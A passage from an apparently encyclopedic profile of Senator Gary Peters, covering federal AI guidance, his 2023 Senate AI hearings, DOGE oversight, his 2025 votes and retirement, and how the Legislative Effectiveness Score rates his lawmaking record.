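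Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the guidance that April. The new memo kept the chief AI officers but gave them the job of "change agents and AI advocates", according to ML Strategies (2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that agencies still had to test AI with a large effect on people in advance, monitor it and allow for human intervention. Agencies also had to offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Remedies and appeals were half of the TAG Act, but the other half, a general duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, does not seem to have survived.

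The memo's main elements outlasted a change of president, though a memo is easier to undo than a law. Congress did less with the bills. H.R. 3775, a House bill from June 2025, aimed to expand AI training in the executive branch, much as Peters's bill for managers had. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act, introduced that September, is unrelated to Peters's bill of the same name and deals with companies' liability for harm their AI products cause.

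### The 2023 hearings

Peters held four hearings on AI in 2023. The first, on March 8, covered its general risks and benefits. The witnesses were Alexandra Reeve Givens of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

The hearing began with a dispute over whether the psychologist Jordan Peterson could testify by video, as Johnson, standing in for Paul, wanted. Peters insisted that witnesses come in person and sit for a staff interview first. He said he had asked Republicans for a name for a month and got one at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Johnson replied that naming witnesses late was normal, and that in six years as chair he had never vetted the other party's choices. He called the rules a pretext and said no Republicans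 would attend, though the transcript in HSGAC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists both him and Rick Scott of Florida as present. Peters offered to hear Peterson at a later session, but Peterson did not appear at any of the next three.

The second hearing, on May 16, was about how agencies use AI. The witnesses were Taka Ariga of the Government Accountability Office, Daniel Ho of Stanford, the former White House AI official Lynne Parker, the journalist Jacob Siegel, and Richard Eppink, a lawyer who had fought Idaho over an algorithm that cut disability benefits. Peters introduced the TAG Act three weeks later.

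On September 14, Peters heard testimony on how agencies buy AI from the computer scientists Rayid Ghani and Fei-Fei Li; Devaki Raj, who had run an AI company; William Roberts, a procurement specialist; and the journalist Michael Shellenberger. Ghani said that agencies often shop for AI without defining the problem they want to solve or asking whether AI is the right tool. He recommended judging each purchase by its specific use and giving agencies common templates, and PREPARED contained versions of both ideas.

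Paul argued in his opening statement that day that the government itself was the danger. He cited a recent appeals court ruling that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressuring social media companies to remove posts, and warned that AI would let them do this on a much larger scale. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was legal. Both senators distrusted government use of AI, but Peters worried mostly about agencies making careless or biased decisions, which notice and appeals can help address. Paul worried that agencies would deliberately use AI against their critics, which those safeguards do little to prevent.

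The last hearing, on November 8, was titled "The Philosophy of AI: Learning from history, shaping our future". Peters told the witnesses that policy and technical fixes were not enough without a closer look at the country's history and values. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) contains a report and transcript of the hearing.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued that technology can develop in different directions and that society can influence which one it takes. By his estimate, automation caused more than half of the rise in US inequality since 1980. Earlier waves of automation did less harm because they also created new tasks for workers. Henry Ford's factories, for example, used electrical machinery that replaced some labor but also created new technical work. He thought AI companies were too focused on imitating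 and replacing people, when the same technology could help an electrician diagnose a rare fault. He suggested taxing digital advertising that relies on personal data, to make room for other business models.

Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, argued that the Constitution divides power and makes it answerable to the public, while AI tends to concentrate power in private systems that people can't see into. She said that "either the law governs AI, or AI governs the law". Courts and legislatures usually respond after harm occurs, and she wanted rules that anticipate it. She also raised the possibility of a constitutional amendment on privacy.

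Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, was more worried about people losing confidence in their ability to govern themselves. She objected to technologists who describe AI's future as out of human hands, because people who believe that may stop trying to control it. She said the United States had regulated steamboats, cars, aircraft and medicines when each was new, and that flying became safer than driving as a result. She also distinguished innovation, which can mean creating a market for something nobody needed, from progress, which has to show up in measures such as life expectancy and literacy. To change companies' incentives, she proposed making those who profit most from AI carry most of its risks, as polluters pay for pollution.

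Johnson doubted any of this would work. He said AI differed from transport because it could learn and perhaps become self-aware, and that he didn't know whether "this dysfunctional place" would find the right answers. He and Acemoglu also disagreed about jobs. Johnson thought college graduates had the most to lose, while Acemoglu expected office workers displaced by AI to compete for lower-paid jobs, so that much of the harm would fall on less educated workers.

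Peters asked the three witnesses whether unfettered innovation would solve everyone's problems, and all of them said no. He had invited nobody who believed it would, so the hearing was a good introduction to the case for steering AI but not much of a test of it. Acemoglu came closest to the other side when he said that nothing better than the market had been invented for producing new ideas. A witness from industry might have pressed the panel on what regulation costs, or on which useful products it would delay.

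### Rules for government as a model for business

Peters saw these bills about federal paperwork as a first step. He told Politico that writing rules for agencies "allows us to test some of these ideas" and that the results could become a model for the commercial sector. He also thought small bills would make senators comfortable with the subject before they tried anything bigger.

This could work in two ways. Congress could see which rules help before imposing them on companies, or the rules could spread without further legislation because the government is such a large customer. Peters said at the September hearing that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. A vendor that has to document and test a product for a federal contract might find it easier to do the same for all its customers.

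Vendors seem to take federal contract terms seriously. When the government's central purchasing agency proposed a clause on AI safeguards, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned that it could limit competition and raise the government's costs. Peters's approach carries a similar risk, because if strict terms drive companies away, agencies get worse tools and the rules cover fewer products.

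But the more serious objection is that some of the biggest risks from AI have little to do with what agencies buy. The day before HSGAC approved the AI LEAD Act, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told another Senate committee that in two to three years AI might supply the missing knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Congress learns almost nothing about preventing that from an appeals process for benefit decisions. Acemoglu's testimony points to a similar gap, since he wanted government to influence which technologies companies develop, not only how people use the finished products.

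Peters never claimed that purchasing rules would be enough. "You've got to start somewhere," he told Politico. Starting with government makes sense for problems that agencies and businesses share, such as biased decisions and systems nobody can explain. But it is a slow way to learn. The budget office took more than three years to issue the guidance that the AI in Government Act required, and in that time ChatGPT came out and reached well over 100 million people.

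## Return to the minority, retirement and measures of his record

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Rand Paul became chair of HSGAC. Peters became ranking member again and lost control of its hearings, bills and subpoenas to Paul, who had opposed his AI bills.

### Oversight and bills in 2025

Peters's most prominent investigation that year looked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the first months of Trump's second term. Without subpoenas, his staff relied on visits to three agencies and on whistleblowers. According to his office's *2025 Year in Review*, whistleblowers reported that DOGE personnel had uploaded Americans' personal information, including Social Security numbers, to a cloud system without the required security controls. An internal assessment at the Social Security Administration had put the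 risk of a catastrophic breach at up to 65 percent. Because that estimate came from the agency and not from Peters's staff, it is harder to dismiss as partisan.

Peters could still get bills through the Senate. The review credits him with 11 that the chamber passed in 2025, compared with 34 in the previous two years. However, the Senate had already passed five of the 11 in the previous Congress, and they died in the House. One of these would create a single application for federal disaster aid, and another would settle the land claims of the Keweenaw Bay Indian Community in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The review also lists two laws on veterans' burial benefits that his office had already counted for 2023–24.

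His clearest success was in the annual defense bill that December. The bill extended the federal government's power to disable dangerous drones through 2031 and, for the first time, let state and local police disable them at certain major events.

### Two votes with Republicans

On January 20, 2025, hours after Trump's inauguration, Peters and 11 other Senate Democrats voted for the Laken Riley Act, according to Roll Call's *These 12 Democrats voted for the GOP immigration bill* (2025). A Venezuelan migrant who had entered the country illegally killed Riley, a 22-year-old nursing student in Georgia. The authorities had not detained him after an earlier shoplifting charge. The act requires detention for undocumented immigrants charged with burglary, theft or shoplifting, even without a conviction. It also lets state attorneys general sue the federal government over harm from its immigration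 policies, according to CBS News' *Sens. Slotkin, Peters vote to approve Laken Riley Act*.

Many Democrats objected to detaining people indefinitely based on an accusation. Chris Coons of Delaware argued in *Senator Coons statement on the Laken Riley Act* (2025) that the act would force officers to pursue shoplifters instead of more dangerous offenders. In a remark quoted in *House passes Laken Riley Act with stronger bipartisan support than last time* by NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, Peters said he supported "border security and keeping Americans safe" without answering either objection.

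Roll Call noted that most of the 12 came from swing states, and it listed Peters as up for re-election. But he announced his retirement eight days later, so his re-election prospects probably don't explain his vote. Elissa Slotkin, Michigan's other senator, voted the same way with nearly six years left in her term.

On March 14, when the government was about to run out of money, Peters voted to end debate on a Republican bill to fund it through September, and then voted against the bill itself. The Senate ended debate 62–38 and passed the bill 54–46, as Lengel (2025) reported in *Why Sen. Peters Voted Against a Government Shutdown*. The first vote mattered far more. It required 60 votes, while passage required only a majority, so it was the Democrats' only chance to stop the bill. Paul was the only Republican to oppose ending debate, so his party needed eight votes from the Democratic side,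 and it got ten.

Peters argued in *Peters Statement on Vote to Prevent Government Shutdown* that a shutdown would let Trump, Musk and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, control which parts of the government stayed open. He said workers they deemed non-essential would be "prime targets" for mass layoffs. Slotkin opposed the bill in both votes, partly because Republicans had offered no assurance that Musk wouldn't redirect the money. A letter campaign on the activist site Action Network told Peters to "step up, or step down".

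Peters's argument would also have applied that fall, when the government did shut down. But in November he voted against advancing the deal to reopen it, according to CBS News' *Sens. Gary Peters, Elissa Slotkin defend their "no" votes*. He had proposed reopening the government with a one-year extension of the Affordable Care Act's tax credits, which lower health insurance costs. Democrats now had a concrete demand, which may have made a shutdown seem more worthwhile to him. Still, his vote suggests that he saw the danger he described in March as one drawback to weigh, not as a reason to avoid every shutdown.

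### Retirement and succession

On January 28, 2025, Peters announced that he would not seek a third term. The Associated Press' *Michigan Democratic Sen. Gary Peters will not seek reelection* (2025) called the decision unexpected. He was 66 and would have been 74 by the end of another term. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he wanted a "new chapter", with time for a new grandchild on the West Coast and for his Harley-Davidson. He also said he "never saw service in Congress as something you do your whole life". He didn't mention that Democrats had lost the Senate 12 weeks earlier, though losing his chairmanship may have made another six years less appealing.

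His departure left Democrats with a difficult seat to defend. Trump had just won Michigan by 1.4 points (Howard, 2025, *Gary Peters not running for reelection in battleground Michigan*).

Abdul El-Sayed, a 42-year-old former public health official, kept Peters's seat for the Democrats in November 2026. He beat Mike Rogers, a former Republican congressman who had also lost Michigan's 2024 Senate race, according to NPR's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026). El-Sayed, who will be the first Muslim senator, ran as a left-wing, antiestablishment candidate. Two days before the election, the Democratic congresswoman Haley Stevens withdrew her support for him and endorsed Rogers.

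Democrats also won control of the Senate that night, with gains in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects*. If Peters had run and won, he would probably have chaired HSGAC again.

Peters gave his farewell speech on December 2, 2026, a month before the end of his term. "Finding compromise is not an act of betrayal," he told the Senate, according to WHMI's *Sen. Peters Delivers Farewell Address from U.S. Senate Floor*. He argued that compromise produces policies that can survive a change of party. He also praised Slotkin and El-Sayed as "two young, dynamic Senators" ready to make big changes.

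### How many laws he wrote

In the speech, Peters cited the 19 standalone bills he wrote that became law in 2021–22, the Daily Press reported. His office counts another 15 for 2023–24. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, gives the same totals.

| Congress | Post on HSGAC | Bills introduced | Passed the Senate | Standalone laws | Bills largely included in others' laws |
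|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Ranking member | 86 | 14 | 10 | Not counted |
| 2021–22 | Chair | 102 | 30 | 19 | 10 |
| 2023–24 | Chair | 152 | 34 | 15 | 10 |

According to his office's *118th Congress in Review*, the 19 laws were the most by any senator in a single Congress in more than 40 years. The review cites the Congressional Research Service and the Senate Historical Office.

Totals like these depend on what counts as a law. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Peters rated most effective senator in 2021-22* credited him with 39 laws for the same two years, but the last two columns of the table add up to 29. The 39 presumably includes more provisions that passed inside other bills.

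Most of the laws were modest. One of those from 2023–24 makes agencies reuse surplus vehicles and office supplies before buying new ones. Another sets a single application deadline for two disaster aid programs, and a third gives the Congressional Budget Office faster access to the data it needs to estimate what bills will cost. Two others named post offices. The more substantial Fire Grants and Safety Act renewed federal programs that help local fire departments hire staff and buy equipment.

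### The Legislative Effectiveness Score

The Center for Effective Lawmaking ranked Peters first in the Senate in all three of those Congresses. Its Legislative Effectiveness Score measures how far a member's own bills advance compared with other members' bills. According to the Center's *Methodology*, the score tracks each bill through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by its own chamber and enactment.

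The Center weights bills by importance. A commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, counts as 1. A substantive bill counts as 5, or as 10 if it is also significant, which the Center judges mainly by how much coverage it got in Congressional Quarterly's publications. The Center then works out each senator's share of the weighted total at each stage, and combines the five shares:

Score = (number of senators ÷ 5) × (sum of the senator's five shares)

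For example, a hypothetical senator with 10 percent of the weighted total at the law stage and 2 percent at each of the other four stages has shares that add up to 18 percent. With 100 senators, the score is (100 ÷ 5) × 0.18 = 3.6. A senator with exactly 1 percent at every stage would score 1, which is also the Senate average.

A bill that becomes law counts at all five stages. It usually adds most to the score at the last stage, because few bills get that far, so each is a larger share of the total.

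*Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman 2025) gives Peters a score of 10.648 for 2023–24. Under the scoring formula, that means he accounted for about a tenth of the Senate's weighted total of bills, averaged across the stages of the legislative process. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, came second with 6.562, and no other senator reached 3.

Peters's office correctly calls this the highest score the Center for Effective Lawmaking has ever recorded for a senator, but that doesn't make 2023–24 his best Congress. He had four more standalone laws in 2021–22, from 50 fewer bills. The Center resets the average score to 1 each Congress, so a senator's score can rise simply because colleagues pass less. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* therefore advises comparing only rankings across Congresses.

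The Center also says it can't judge whether the laws work. It gives no credit for blocking a bill, helping with someone else's, or running an investigation that doesn't lead to a bill, so Peters's January 6 inquiry and DOGE report add nothing to his score by themselves. The weights are crude, since a new deadline for disaster aid can count the same as a much larger law that Congressional Quarterly hardly covered.

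Since the 2021–22 Congress, the Center has also credited senators whose bills became law as part of other legislation. It uses software to look for matching five-word sequences in bills and laws. If a law contains a substantial part of a senator's bill, the senator gets credit as though the bill itself had passed. The change reflects how Congress now works, but it makes little difference to most senators' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher between the old and new versions in the Senate.

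### How much the chair helped

The Center accounts for a chair's advantages by estimating a benchmark for each senator based on seniority, majority or minority status, and whether the senator chairs a committee or subcommittee. Senators who score more than 1.5 times their benchmark exceed expectations, and Peters did so in four Congresses in a row. The average Senate committee chair scored 1.51 in 2023–24, and Peters scored seven times that. He had 15 standalone laws, while Amy Klobuchar and Jon Tester, who chaired other committees, had three and four, respectively.

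The benchmark can't completely separate Peters's skill from his post, because it treats all committee chairs alike. HSGAC deals with federal property, agency management and disaster aid, which produce many small bills that few people oppose. In *Highlights from the New 117th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, Volden and Wiseman report that 43 of his 102 bills in 2021–22 concerned government operations or emergency management. They called his success "perhaps unsurprising" given how many of his bills went to his own committee.

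Peters's record in 2019–20, when he was in the minority, is the best evidence that the chair was not the main reason for his high legislative effectiveness scores. He scored 5.015, while the highest-scoring Republican, Marco Rubio, scored 3.589. His ten laws beat the previous record of seven for a minority senator. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Highlights from the New 116th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, no other minority senator had ranked first since the data began in 1973, apart from 2001–02, when control of the Senate changed partway through.

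Peters was running for re-election when he placed first in 2019–20, and senators tend to get more done in the Congress before they face voters. But he stayed first in the next two Congresses, when he was not on the ballot. His 2019–20 result may also reflect his position as HSGAC's ranking member, which gave him more influence over its bills than an ordinary minority senator had.

For 2023–24, the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2025) ranked Peters the top Democratic senator on both education and energy, two areas outside the committee's field. These results are less convincing than they look because senators usually pass so few bills in any one field that a single law can put someone at the top.

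The Center scores a Congress only after it ends, so it has no score yet for 2025–26. That score will be Peters's first since 2019–20 for a Congress in which he did not chair the committee.

### Bipartisanship and spending

Apart from the post office bills, every standalone law Peters sponsored from 2019 to 2024 had at least one Republican cosponsor. This Republican support also helps explain his high rank on a second measure, the Bipartisan Index, published by the Lugar Center and Georgetown University. The index tracks how often members cosponsor bills from the other party and how often their own bills attract cosponsors from it. According to his office's *Peters Rated The #1 Most Effective U.S. Senator*, he ranked third for 2021–22 and second in 2023. The Lugar Center's 2023 ranking placed him behind only the Republican Susan Collins.

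Working across party lines probably helped Peters pass bills, but it isn't the only way to do so. Ted Cruz ranked 89th in the Lugar Center's *Bipartisan Index Senate Scores* for 2023 but had the fifth-highest effectiveness score in the Senate for 2023–24. The index also excludes senators' votes, so Peters's votes on the Laken Riley Act and the spending bill did not affect his rank.

The Mackinac Center, a Michigan research group that favors free markets and limited government, criticizes Peters in *Gary Peters' Senate legacy* (2026) for supporting nearly every major expansion of federal spending while in the Senate. Its examples include the CARES Act and American Rescue Plan during the pandemic, the 2021 infrastructure law and the Inflation Reduction Act. It also objects to the $2 billion he secured for the older kinds of computer chips that carmakers use. The National Taxpayers Union, which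 campaigns for lower taxes and spending, ranked him 94th of 100 senators for 2025.

The Mackinac Center credits Peters with reducing waste and acknowledges that he was only one of 100 senators. Its main charge is that he was inconsistent, warning about the national debt while voting for bills that increased it. The charge has some merit, but some of the examples reveal more about him than others. The Senate passed the CARES Act 96–0, and 19 Republicans voted for the infrastructure bill. The American Rescue Plan is better evidence, since it passed without any Republican votes and Congress paid for it by borrowing. But tax cuts also add to the debt, and in 2025 Peters opposed the Republican tax and spending law, which his office said would add more than $3 trillion to the deficit.
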